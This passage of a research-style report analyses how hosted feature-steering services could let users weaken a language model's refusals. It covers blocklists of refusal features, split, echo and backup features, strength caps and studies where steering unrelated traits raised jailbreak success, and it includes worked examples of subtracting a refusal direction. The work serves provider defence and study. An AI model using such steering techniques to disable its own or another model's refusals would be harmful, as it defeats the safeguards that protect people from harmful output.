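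The constant push used in the evaluation is the same edit as the clamping in the earlier paper when the feature is otherwise inactive. If the steering factors are also multiples of a feature's maximum, as the citation of the earlier paper for the method suggests, then the scam email came from a setting of 10, at which general ability would already have suffered. A cap at 5 would have prevented that setting but still allowed the change of persona at −2. Neither publication reports whether a weaker setting would also have produced the scam email.

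### Effects on the wrong target

At steering factors between −5 and 5, many features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while turning up a feature for left-wing politics reduced it by 47%. At a factor of 5, a feature for balancing multiple perspectives cut the age-bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

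Other results were harder to predict. Moving the gender-bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10%, though a user going by the label might have expected it to fall. The same change raised the age-bias score by 13%, even though the feature is not necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%.

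Anthropic calls these off-target effects and attributes them to researchers choosing features by the text that activates them rather than the behaviour they cause. The tests were noisy because the researchers took only ten answers per question, and they covered only 29 of millions of features.

Ordinary prompts had similar side effects. Durmus reports that the model's share of anti-immigration answers ranged from about 16% to 51% depending on which position on abortion it was told to hold. Steering may therefore be no less precise than prompting. The two still differ for refusal. Developers train models to refuse under a wide variety of prompts, but nothing in these publications suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude 3 Sonnet to keep refusing while someone changed its activations.

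Anthropic applied the steering to both the user's question and the model's answer. This could affect refusal, since Zhao and colleagues' experiments on open models suggest that a model detects harm while processing a request and determines whether to refuse shortly afterwards. Steering during both stages could interfere with either. Anthropic suggested steering only the response as a cleaner way to measure bias, but did not test this as a safeguard.

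### A menu without refusal features

The 29 features include one labelled "Refusal, denial, inability" and another that Durmus describes as a general "safety consciousness" feature. Anthropic had therefore identified at least one feature that an attacker would want, and could easily have left it off a menu of steerable features. Its researchers steered both features but tested the effects on knowledge, bias and political opinions, so the published results contain no refusal rates for harmful requests.

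Leaving out features with "refusal" in the label removes the ones that are active on text about refusing. Off-target effects mean that some of the remaining features may change refusal too. The toy example from the first section shows the simplest way this can happen. With the refusal direction at r = (1, 0) and a request at h = (5, 2), suppose the menu offers a feature with direction d = (−0.6, 0.8) and an innocent label. Adding it at strength 5 gives

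h′ = (5, 2) + 5·(−0.6, 0.8) = (2, 6)

The refusal coordinate falls from 5 to 2, the same drop as when the user subtracted the refusal direction itself at strength 3. In general, adding a feature at strength m changes the refusal coordinate by m(d·r), so a small overlap can have a large effect at high strength. A feature with no overlap can still affect refusal if later layers combine it with the refusal direction.

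The evaluation does not show how common such features are. It measured off-target effects between related subjects, such as gender and age or abortion and immigration, and a feature for bridges may well have no effect on refusal. An off-target effect can also make the model refuse more. But in the scam-email result, a feature without a refusal label overrode a refusal in Claude, and a menu screened only by labels could have included that feature.

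A provider can fix this by measuring refusal for each feature before offering it. If it offered 29 features at nine strengths, as many as in Anthropic's knowledge tests, there would be 261 settings, and it could test them all on a few hundred harmful requests. If users can combine two features, the number of settings exceeds 25,000. Anthropic considered it too expensive to collect more than ten answers per question even when testing one feature at a time, so a provider would probably have to limit combinations or accept that it had tested only some of them.

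### Fixed edits, menus and free vectors

| Design | What the user controls | What the provider can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed edit, as in Golden Gate Claude | The text only | The exact edited model |
| A limited menu, as in the Beta Steering API | The choice of features, and perhaps their strengths | Every single setting, but few combinations |
| Arbitrary vectors, as on Neuronpedia for open models | Any direction, at any strength the service allows | A sample of possible edits |

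If the edit is fixed, an attacker can use only the usual text-based methods. The edit may have accidentally weakened refusal, but the provider can find that out by testing the edited model like any other new release.

A menu's protection depends heavily on its size. If users can combine features with directions d₁, …, d_K at strengths of their choosing, the total edit is

m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + m_K d_K

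Combinations of a few dozen features cover a small part of an activation space that has thousands of dimensions, and a user can subtract only the part of the refusal direction that falls within it. The user can subtract more of that direction as the provider adds independent features. Once there are as many independent features as dimensions, the user can build any vector at that point in the model, and removing the refusal features achieves little. A menu of millions of features would therefore not restrict the user unless the provider also limited strengths and combinations.

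Supplying arbitrary vectors gives users the most power but takes the most work. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with steering vectors made from only a few examples, and in most cases the vectors failed to change Claude's behaviour as intended, even where the corresponding feature succeeded. A menu of features can therefore help an unskilled attacker more than an interface that accepts uploaded vectors, because the provider has already found directions that work. This advantage may disappear with more data, since the refusal directions that worked on open models came from much larger sets of examples. The Anthropic researchers also caution that their negative result does not rule out such vectors in general.

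### Steering by the provider

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that modified the model at run time to restrict what users could get from it, the opposite of disabling refusal. The safeguard was meant to stop the model from helping others develop frontier language models. According to a passage from the original system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its methods included prompt modification and steering vectors, and users would not be able to see it. Willison (2026) also drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days. The revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) no longer mentions steering vectors. It confirms that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but does not specify which of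 the listed methods Anthropic used. Early prototypes of this kind of restriction caused repeated reasoning failures as a side effect. The replacement is a classifier that detects requests for help developing frontier language models. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model then answers these requests, with a notice to the user, while the API blocks them by default and gives a reason.

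## Finding the features that carry refusal, from Phi-3 Mini onward

A provider can block only the refusal features it has found. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. They wanted to strengthen refusal, but a provider would need to do much the same search to build a blocklist. Their work and the later studies used small open models, so the results are only suggestive for closed ones.

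### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and identified 52 candidates by recording which features were active while the model refused a single request for weapon-making instructions. They then clamped each candidate to a high value in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a public set of harmful and harmless requests. Two features stood out, raising the refusal rate for harmful requests in this sample from 58% to 97% and 84%, respectively.

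The researchers tested the stronger feature more fully at two settings. In the multi-turn attacks, another language model gradually led the conversation toward a harmful request.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
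| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

A feature found from one refusal therefore affected refusals of many other kinds of request. The extra false refusals are unsurprising, but the loss of accuracy is harder to explain. The steered model never refused a benchmark question, but it got more of them wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far too often. Running the autoencoder without clamping changed the scores by about three points at most, so the clamp caused the loss of accuracy.

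Clamping a feature to a high value seems to damage the model whatever the feature is about. When O'Brien and colleagues turned up a feature for Western philosophy as a control, accuracy fell at least as much as it had with the refusal features, and one steered answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This casts doubt on their suggestion that refusal features may be entangled with general ability. Lower values did much less damage. With both refusal features clamped to 5, attacks that append optimised nonsense text succeeded 8% of the time instead of 54%, while the MMLU score fell by less than five points and the GSM8K score rose slightly.

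Turning up some of the 52 candidate features made refusals less common. The philosophy feature cut refusals of harmful requests from 58% to 34%. Another feature cut them to 35% and also cut refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 1%. These figures measure only refusals, so an answer that rambled about philosophy would count as a non-refusal even if it gave no harmful help. Still, a provider that blocked only the features that increase refusal would leave these two available.

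O'Brien and colleagues argue that misuse of feature steering requires direct access to a model's weights, but a steering interface removes that requirement.

### Turning features down

A feature that causes refusals when turned up may not be necessary for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) adapted the Phi-3 method to choose features to switch off in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the attack success rate reached only 10% on Gemma and 7% on Llama. Their own search started from the refusal direction and kept the features whose removal made a difference. Switching those off made Gemma answer 33% of 861 harmful requests and Llama 70%. Switching off equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced five harmful answers from Gemma and none from Llama.

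The better search needed far more features, 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama across all requests combined. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the Phi-3 method and selects one refusal feature in each of two Qwen3 models. A blocklist of one feature per model could omit most of the features an attacker would use.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, needed only 20 features for each request. The researchers then made a separate list of features for each of seven kinds of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list. Clamping these shared features disabled refusal more effectively than clamping the features specific to one kind of harm, even on requests of that kind. The researchers concluded that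 the shared features carry refusal itself, while the specific ones represent harmful content.

They also tested whether the harm features act upstream of the refusal features. Clamping the harm features to negative values reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Random feature sets a hundred times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore help switch on the refusal features, which fits the order that Zhao and colleagues found with plain directions. The remaining half of the activity may come from harm features the search missed or from other sources.

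A provider might therefore have to block both groups. The harm features seem less risky in Llama, where clamping them alone largely failed to disable refusal.

In an updated version of their study of eleven refusal types, Joad and colleagues report that between 878 and 893 features appear on all eleven lists in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The earlier version reported between 421 and 591.

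| Study | Model | Features | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini | 2 | Largest increases in refusal when turned up |
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 7 | Shared by seven kinds of harm |
| Yeo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | Shared by seven kinds of harm |
| Prakash and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 2,538 | Switching them off led to answers to 33% of requests |
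| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 110 | Switching them off led to answers to 70% of requests |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 878–893 per layer | Among the 1,000 most specific to refused requests in all eleven categories |

The counts differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things. The figure from Joad and colleagues depends on their cut-off of 1,000, and many of those features may do little. Steering with an average of ten features was enough to make the model refuse most prompts, both harmful and harmless.

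### Split features and backups

A sparse autoencoder can split one concept across several features, a problem known as feature splitting. A small autoencoder might learn one feature for refusing, while a larger one might learn separate features for refusing requests about weapons, privacy and fraud. The near-duplicate features that Goodfire found in Llama pose the same problem.

Missing one of these features can be enough to defeat a blocklist. In the toy example from the first section, a request produces h = (5, 2), with refusal on the first coordinate. Suppose two features share the direction (1, 0), with values 3 and 2, and the provider blocks only the first. The user clamps the second to −3, which gives

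h′ = (5, 2) + (−3 − 2)·(1, 0) = (0, 2)

The refusal component is gone. If the provider had also banned negative settings, the user could have lowered the second feature only to zero, leaving (3, 2). Such a ban is simple to enforce, but it would also hurt legitimate users, because Goodfire found that preventing a behaviour often requires negative values.

Some features also act as backups. Of the features that Prakash and colleagues identified, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the harmful requests. When the researchers left these alone and switched off only the active ones, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive features probably switch on once the others are off and restore some of the refusals. A provider that records only the features active during normal refusals would miss them.

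This redundancy can help the provider, because a user who cannot reach the backup features will disable fewer refusals. It can also help the attacker, because blocking one set of features may leave another that works. In Llama, another set of features, found later in the search, disabled refusal in 330 of 372 cases without any edit to the original set. In Gemma, the same test succeeded in only 8 cases. Both experiments changed many features at once, so limiting the number of edits per request might stop attacks like these.

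A list of refusal features also applies only to the autoencoder it came from. Prakash and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features, so a provider that retrained its autoencoder would have to search again.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Part of the refusal signal may not appear in any feature. Yeo and colleagues passed the refusal direction through Gemma's autoencoder, and the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Since 0.86² is about 0.74, the reconstruction captured roughly three quarters of the direction's squared length. Further training the autoencoder on chat conversations raised the similarity to 0.98, which leaves only about 4% missing.

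If users can only adjust features from a menu, they can affect the missing part, which belongs to the error term, only through other features that overlap with it. If users can upload their own vectors, a provider that screens each one by comparing it with blocked features could let through a vector that points mostly along the missing part.

### Labels describe when a feature fires

An autoencoder learns separate weights for when a feature activates and for what it adds to the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls these operations reading and writing, and points out that either can be easy to interpret when the other is not. Steering works through writing, but feature labels usually come from the text that activates the feature, so they describe reading.

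*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks one model's refusal direction into seven features, mostly related to tone, such as hedging, official language and apology. Only one produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. That feature ranked fourth by how well its activity separated refusals from wrong answers. The comparison with wrong answers suggests that these were not refusals of harmful requests, so this ranking may not hold for safety refusals.

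Labels also do poorly on harmful requests. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found have labels about programming or punctuation. One of the Llama refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found is labelled as references to advertising and promotional content. A label can also depend on which examples the labelling model sees. When Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same feature from different sets of prompts, one set produced "Malware and doxxing requests" and another produced a label about requests with missing input.

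Prakash and colleagues found that human readers could not reliably tell which kinds of harm a feature concerned. Three people judged this from feature descriptions and example texts, and the majority's answer matched the kinds of harmful request that actually activated the feature only 13% of the time.

Even a correct label does not prove what a feature does, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) similarly shows, using a toy model with known true features, that a learned feature can point in exactly the right direction and still fail to activate when the concept is present.

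A provider can measure refusal for each feature on a small menu, but doing so for a whole autoencoder would require far more tests. On Phi-3 Mini, testing all 24,576 features on 250 prompts would require about 6 million answers for a single setting. For the roughly 12 million working features in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder, the same test would require 3 billion.

### Legitimate uses of the same features

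Blocking a feature stops users from steering it but doesn't remove it from the model, so a blocklist doesn't reduce the model's abilities. It does limit what customers can control. If hedging, formality and apology are part of how a model refuses, a long blocklist removes some of the controls over tone that software developers want most. Programming and punctuation features could also be useful to them.

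A developer might have a legitimate reason to weaken refusal. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 22% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to include safe questions that sound dangerous. Turning down the features that carry refusal seems to reduce a model's other abilities only slightly. When Yeo and colleagues turned down their selected features, Gemma lost 2.1 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on ARC, while Llama gained half a point on GSM8K and lost 4.1 on ARC. Such small losses make the edit attractive to honest developers, but they also mean that an attacker would be left with a capable model.

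### Features compared with plain vectors

A menu of features may be a weaker tool for attackers than a free choice of vector. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, offers some support because simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, but it tests steering toward concepts in general, not the removal of refusal. Yeo and colleagues, studying refusal, treated ablation of the plain refusal direction as the upper bound that feature-based methods try to approach. The earlier comparison on Claude favoured features, but its vectors came from only a few examples.

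*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the AxBench result. When they used labelled data to choose and describe the features, autoencoder steering came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. Much of the earlier weakness may have come from choosing the wrong features. Better labels and search tools would make a provider's menu of features more useful to honest customers, but they would also make any refusal features the provider had failed to block easier to find.

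## Goodfire's hosted steering service and its removed features

Goodfire ran a steering service with a feature blocklist and published some details about the features it removed. In September 2024, it opened a chat page where visitors could steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its Ember API followed a few months later and served Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had withdrawn both the chat page and the API by February 2026.

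Anyone could download the same Llama models and disable refusal themselves, so Goodfire's restrictions protected very little. They are still a useful example of a design that a closed-model provider might copy.

### Three safeguards

Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours, according to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. It also monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could email to request the removed features for study. Goodfire promised to evaluate each request carefully but gave no criteria for approval.

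The earlier chat page had similar protections. Goodfire also filtered the text samples it showed for each feature. Hiding unpleasant samples doesn't protect refusal, which suggests that ordinary content moderation was a large part of the aim.

If a user disabled refusal, only the filter on inputs and outputs would still work. Goodfire did not publish the filter's error rates, and such classifiers vary widely in accuracy. It is also unclear whether the filter checked anything besides chat messages. If it did not, it would have missed requests sent to Auto Steer, Ember's function for choosing features from a description, including a request for a model that never refuses.

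### What the removal figures count

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which never or almost never activate, and Goodfire did not publish a separate count of these.

The figures are therefore upper limits on how many harmful features Goodfire removed. Of every 1,000 features, it removed about 300 from the smaller model's autoencoder and 35 from the larger one's. If 290 of the 300 were dead but only 5 of the 35 were, Goodfire would have removed 10 harmful features per thousand from the smaller model's autoencoder and 30 from the larger one's. The larger model would then have had stricter moderation despite its much lower published figure. Other splits between dead and harmful features would give the opposite result.

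It would not be surprising if a large share of the features were dead. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of features were dead, meaning they stayed inactive throughout a large sample of text. Goodfire had also seen the number of dead features in its Llama-3-8B autoencoders rise sharply when it trained them on more varied data.

Users lose almost nothing when dead features are removed. The labelling method needs text that activates a feature, and a dead feature has little or none. The chat page also capped each feature's strength at its highest recorded value, so users could not have steered a feature whose recorded maximum was zero.

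Even with an exact count of harmful features, we would know little about refusal, because an attacker may need only a few features to disable it. Yeo and colleagues found ten features in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed to refusal across seven kinds of harm. The feature numbers in Goodfire's sample output for Llama 3 8B exceed 65,000. Ten out of 65,000 is about 0.015%, so a provider could remove 30% of an autoencoder's features and leave all ten in place.

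### Graphic content and refusal

According to Goodfire, most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. They came from the training data, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Turning up a feature that is active on violent text should make the model write more of it, while turning down a feature that helps the model refuse should make it answer. A removal list aimed at graphic crime could therefore miss refusal features entirely. If Goodfire's autoencoder worked like the one that Yeo and colleagues studied for Llama 3.1 8B, the company removed the features less useful for disabling refusal.

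The list may still have blocked another way to override refusals. In Anthropic's test on Claude, turning up a feature about scam emails overrode a refusal to write one. Removing features for criminal content would prevent similar edits for the subjects on the list. None of Goodfire's categories mentions refusal, though "malicious behaviours" is broad enough that it could have included some refusal-related features.

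Complete removal also prevents honest customers from using the features as safeguards. Ember let customers write a rule that stopped the model when a chosen feature became too active, and Goodfire's documentation gives the example of a feature for inappropriate content. Features for graphic crime would be useful in such a rule. A provider could make those features read-only, but Goodfire's posts describe only removal.

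Making features read-only would not fully solve the problem, because an autoencoder that is good for steering may be poor at detection. Goodfire found that steering works better with smaller, sparser autoencoders near the middle of a model. Detection is likely to work better with larger ones in early or late layers, so a provider might have to train and maintain one of each.

### Refusal features on the menu

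Goodfire publicly demonstrated the use of at least one refusal feature to defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusal training. According to its launch post for Ember, the defence worked by "turning up the model's refusal feature" when the model's features matched a jailbreak pattern. Goodfire claimed that this made the model far more robust without affecting its performance.

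That claim is more plausible than it may seem from the Phi-3 experiments, in which O'Brien and colleagues turned up refusal features on every request and badly damaged accuracy. Goodfire's rule applied only when it detected a jailbreak, so most ordinary requests would have run without the edit.

Goodfire's *Jailbreak Resistance*, a page in the company's customer documentation, presents the same idea as something customers could build themselves by searching for features that distinguish two sets of conversations. Goodfire tested it on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and reported a drastic improvement but gave no rates. Customers could probably steer at least one refusal feature, since publishing the page for them would make little sense otherwise.

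No documentation shows whether customers could turn that feature down. Ember's general steering command accepted negative values, and Goodfire's examples include one. The company may have blocked negative values for refusal on its servers, but it doesn't mention such a block in its posts, nor does it report anyone using Ember to weaken refusal.

A provider in this position has a reason to keep refusal features available, since removing them would also disable the jailbreak defence. It could allow positive settings and reject negative ones, so that the worst a customer could do with the refusal feature is cause false refusals in their own application. This restriction would not stop indirect effects. On Phi-3, for example, turning up a feature for Western philosophy made refusals less common.

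### Echo features and self-repair

Goodfire called the near-duplicates in its autoencoders echo features and traced them to the way it trained the autoencoders. The training penalty is the sum of the feature values. Suppose that a concept needs a contribution of size 1 along a direction d. One feature can supply it, or two features with the same direction can supply half each:

½d + ½d = d, with penalty ½ + ½ = 1

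The reconstruction and the penalty are the same in both cases, so training does not favor merging the two features. Goodfire noted that a different penalty would reduce the problem. If the penalty adds up each value raised to a power p below 1, a single feature with value 1 has a penalty of 1, while two features with value ½ each have a larger penalty of 2·(½)^p, or about 1.41 when p = ½.

Echoes make it harder to suppress a behaviour than to cause it. In one of Goodfire's tutorials, turning up a single joke feature was enough to fill an answer about the moon with puns. To make the model unfunny, the tutorial set three joke-related features to −0.4. When asked for a joke, the model still tried to tell one, saying it would be delighted to share one and then producing a flat remark about making wishes. This is a single example, and the tutorial does not show what turning down only one feature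 would have done.

Goodfire suspected that self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for something an edit has removed, also contributed to the difficulty. Later layers may amplify the change when a user turns a feature up, but restore what was lost when a user turns one down. For features that hardly responded to steering at all, the company guessed that later layers may compute part of the feature after the point where the autoencoder sits, so the edit doesn't affect that part. Goodfire tested neither explanation.

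Like backup features, echoes can either weaken or strengthen a blocklist. A user may steer the echoes of a blocked feature instead, or the service may offer too few of them to suppress the behaviour. The outcome depends on how many echoes there are, how strongly the user can steer each one and how much the model compensates for the edits.

As a made-up example, suppose that refusal depends on five echoes, each with a value of 2 and a recorded maximum of 3, and that the model refuses whenever their total is at least 6. The total starts at 10. If users may set a feature as low as −3, editing one echo can lower the total to 5, and the model answers. If later layers restore half of every reduction, the same edit lowers the total only to 7.5, and the user must edit a second echo. If the provider bans negative values, editing an echo lowers the total by at most 2, or by 1 if later layers restore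 half.

| Lowest setting allowed | Reduction restored by later layers | Echoes the user needs | Echoes the provider must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | None | 1 | 5 |
| −3 | Half | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | None | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | Half | 5 | 1 |

If negative settings are allowed and there is no repair, the blocklist fails when it misses a single echo. Blocking any one of the five is enough when settings cannot go below zero and repair is strong. A provider that cannot find every echo can therefore gain a lot by banning negative settings, though the ban also blocks legitimate edits that depend on them.

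Prakash and colleagues found a second working set of refusal features in Llama, which helps an attacker if the service allows many edits at once. Ember's documentation shows customers setting several features together and does not mention a maximum.

Ember also had a function, documented in Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, that returned a feature's nearest neighbours, ten by default. A user who had found one refusal feature could have used this function to look for others. A provider can run the same search before users do, starting from each feature it plans to block, and also block any neighbours that affect refusal.

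### Limits on steering strength

The chat page capped each feature at its own recorded maximum in both directions, so the limit varied with the feature's normal range. Goodfire included negative settings so that users could block a feature, although the autoencoder itself never produces negative values. A similar limit would have prevented the edit that led Claude to write the scam email, in which Anthropic's researchers set a feature to ten times its maximum.

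Ember seems to have had looser limits on steering values. Its documentation describes values as "typically between -1 and 1", which sounds more like advice than a limit. Judging by the source code Goodfire published, the client software did not check the range, though the company's servers may have. Customers could also switch a feature on or off without choosing a number. The preset for "off" was −0.3, perhaps because setting a feature to zero often had too little effect.

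A Goodfire demonstration shows what a cap on steering strength might achieve. The company asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech. At a strength of 0.4, some pirate phrases appeared, and by about 0.5 the style had changed completely. Most facts were still right at 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4.

Capping steering strength at 1 would have prevented the worst errors but still allowed the complete change in style. If refusal responds in the same way, an attacker could switch it off at a moderate strength and still get mostly accurate answers. Goodfire tested pirate speech, not refusal, so the strength at which refusal would fail is unknown. Providers should also measure accuracy separately, because Claude's scores for coherence and pirate style stayed high even at 1.4.

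A limit on each feature does not limit their combined effect. If the three joke features in the tutorial had pointed in exactly the same direction, setting each to −0.4 would have moved the activations by 1.2, more than a single feature could at a setting of −1. A provider can instead limit the length of the whole edit:

‖m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + m_K d_K‖ ≤ L

Three features of strength 0.4 that share a direction produce a combined change of length 1.2. If their directions are at right angles, the length is 0.4 × √3, or about 0.69. A limit on the combined length would therefore restrict a user who adds features that share a direction more than one who makes three unrelated changes. Goodfire's documentation doesn't mention such a limit.

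### Releasing the autoencoders

In January 2025 Goodfire published the autoencoders for both Ember models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* identifies them as the ones that powered Ember, but does not mention moderation. The model cards for both autoencoders, however, state that Goodfire removed toxic features before the release and that safety researchers can ask Goodfire for them.

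Goodfire removed some features from the autoencoders it released, but its other restrictions applied only on its own servers. Someone who downloaded an autoencoder and the matching Llama model could steer the remaining features at any strength, without text filtering or monitoring.

Removing feature j from the file only moves its contribution, f_j d, from the reconstruction ĥ to the error term ε:

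h = (ĥ − f_j d) + (ε + f_j d)

The user can no longer use the control labelled j, but anyone with the weights can get an equivalent control in other ways. They can use the plain refusal direction, which requires no autoencoder. A more determined user could train a new autoencoder, since the chat data is public and Goodfire had described much of its method.

Goodfire justified the release by arguing that autoencoders for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. This argument did not rely on the blocklist, and the provider of a much more capable closed model could not make it. Goodfire also promised to develop safety evaluations as it moved to larger models.

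Publishing an autoencoder while keeping the model's weights secret would carry a different risk. Outsiders couldn't run the model themselves, but they could compare the directions of all the remaining features offline, work out which ones overlap, and choose the most promising ones on the hosted service. A provider that depends on a blocklist therefore has good reason to keep its autoencoder private.

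### Tests of the safeguards

Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, on using feature steering to find vulnerabilities in models. In its account of the collaboration, Goodfire wrote that steering towards or away from particular features can "elicit jailbreaks", so it knew about the danger from the start. It reported no attack success rate and no attempt to get past its own restrictions.

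*Mind the Coherence Gap* describes an outside user's week-long test of Ember's steering in January 2025. The test measured how well steering produced a desired behaviour and how coherent the answers remained. Prompting was cheaper and more reliable than steering. For the largest model, features chosen by hand or by a language model worked better than those chosen by Auto Steer. The author warned that the numbers were only rough indications. The results suggest that Ember was an awkward tool for its intended purpose, but the project did not test whether users could disable refusal.

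No one appears to have published an independent test of Goodfire's safeguards. The service is gone, so nobody can measure how well its text filter worked. Researchers could still test the blocklist, because the moderated autoencoders and the Llama weights are public. They could steer the model using only the remaining features, within the strength limits described above, and count how many harmful requests it answers.

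## Steering for unrelated traits that weakens refusal

Four studies of open-weight models suggest that steering for tone, opinion or format often affects refusal too. A provider that blocks every feature and vector it knows to control refusal, but lets customers steer everything else, may therefore fail to protect refusal. Most of the accidental effects the studies measured are small, but a few are very large, and a control's name is a poor guide to its effect on refusal.

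### Nine traits in six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) chose nine traits with no explicit connection to refusal, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. To make a steering vector for each trait, they ran the model twice on each of a set of multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that showed the trait and once with the answer that didn't. They then averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter, the only place where the two texts differed.

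They added the vectors to Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and counted how many of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests each model answered. They then repeated the test with two simple text attacks. One tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable sentence, and the other bans apologies, disclaimers and similar wording.

Across all conditions, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points and fell by as much as 50. Without a text attack, the shift was typically below 15 points. The averages, which count increases and decreases alike and cover all traits and strengths, are smaller still:

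| Model | Plain request | Agreeable opening | Refusal wording banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

A single steering vector can greatly increase attack success even when the average across vectors is low. In the paper's most striking example, steering Qwen2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 4% to 42%.

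Steering and text attacks can also succeed together where each fails alone. Qwen2.5 14B refused to explain counterfeiting when the researchers steered it toward sycophancy, and also when they told it to open its answer agreeably without steering it. When they did both, it gave instructions. A provider that tested its controls only on plain requests would have missed this.

Ordinary quality tests might not reveal the problem either. For three of the traits, the researchers measured accuracy on MMLU. It changed by at most 3.2 points in four of the six models, but by up to 8.5 points in Llama-2 and 12.3 in Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma is one of the four, but it scored 22% with or without steering. Guessing would give 25%, so the test is uninformative for that model.

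### Why a trait's name predicts little

Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models answer more harmful requests. Steering toward coordination with other AIs or toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer, even though coordination with other AIs sounds like a safety risk.

Li and colleagues explain these effects by how much each vector overlaps with the refusal direction. As in the earlier toy example, a vector that points partly against that direction lowers the refusal component, whatever the vector is called. Researchers name a vector after the trait they used to choose their examples, but it also captures anything else that differed between the examples' activations. A model may represent hostile statements about a group much as it represents requests it was trained to refuse. That would explain the LGBTQ result, although the study doesn't test it.

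To check the explanation, the researchers calculated how much each vector changed the attack success rate (ASR) per unit of strength:

s = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model, using its nine vectors:

s ≈ a + b · cos(v, r)

Under the agreeable-opening attack, this line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in s (R² ≥ 0.85) in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, R² was 0.02. Steering barely changed that model's attack success rate here, so there was little variation to explain. Its R² was 0.66 on plain requests and 0.88 when the prompt banned refusal wording.

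For Qwen2.5 32B, b was −193 under the agreeable-opening attack. The line therefore predicts that a trait whose similarity to the refusal direction is 0.1 lower than another's will add about 19 more percentage points to the attack success rate per unit of strength. On plain requests b was −29, so the same difference in similarity would add only about 3 points.

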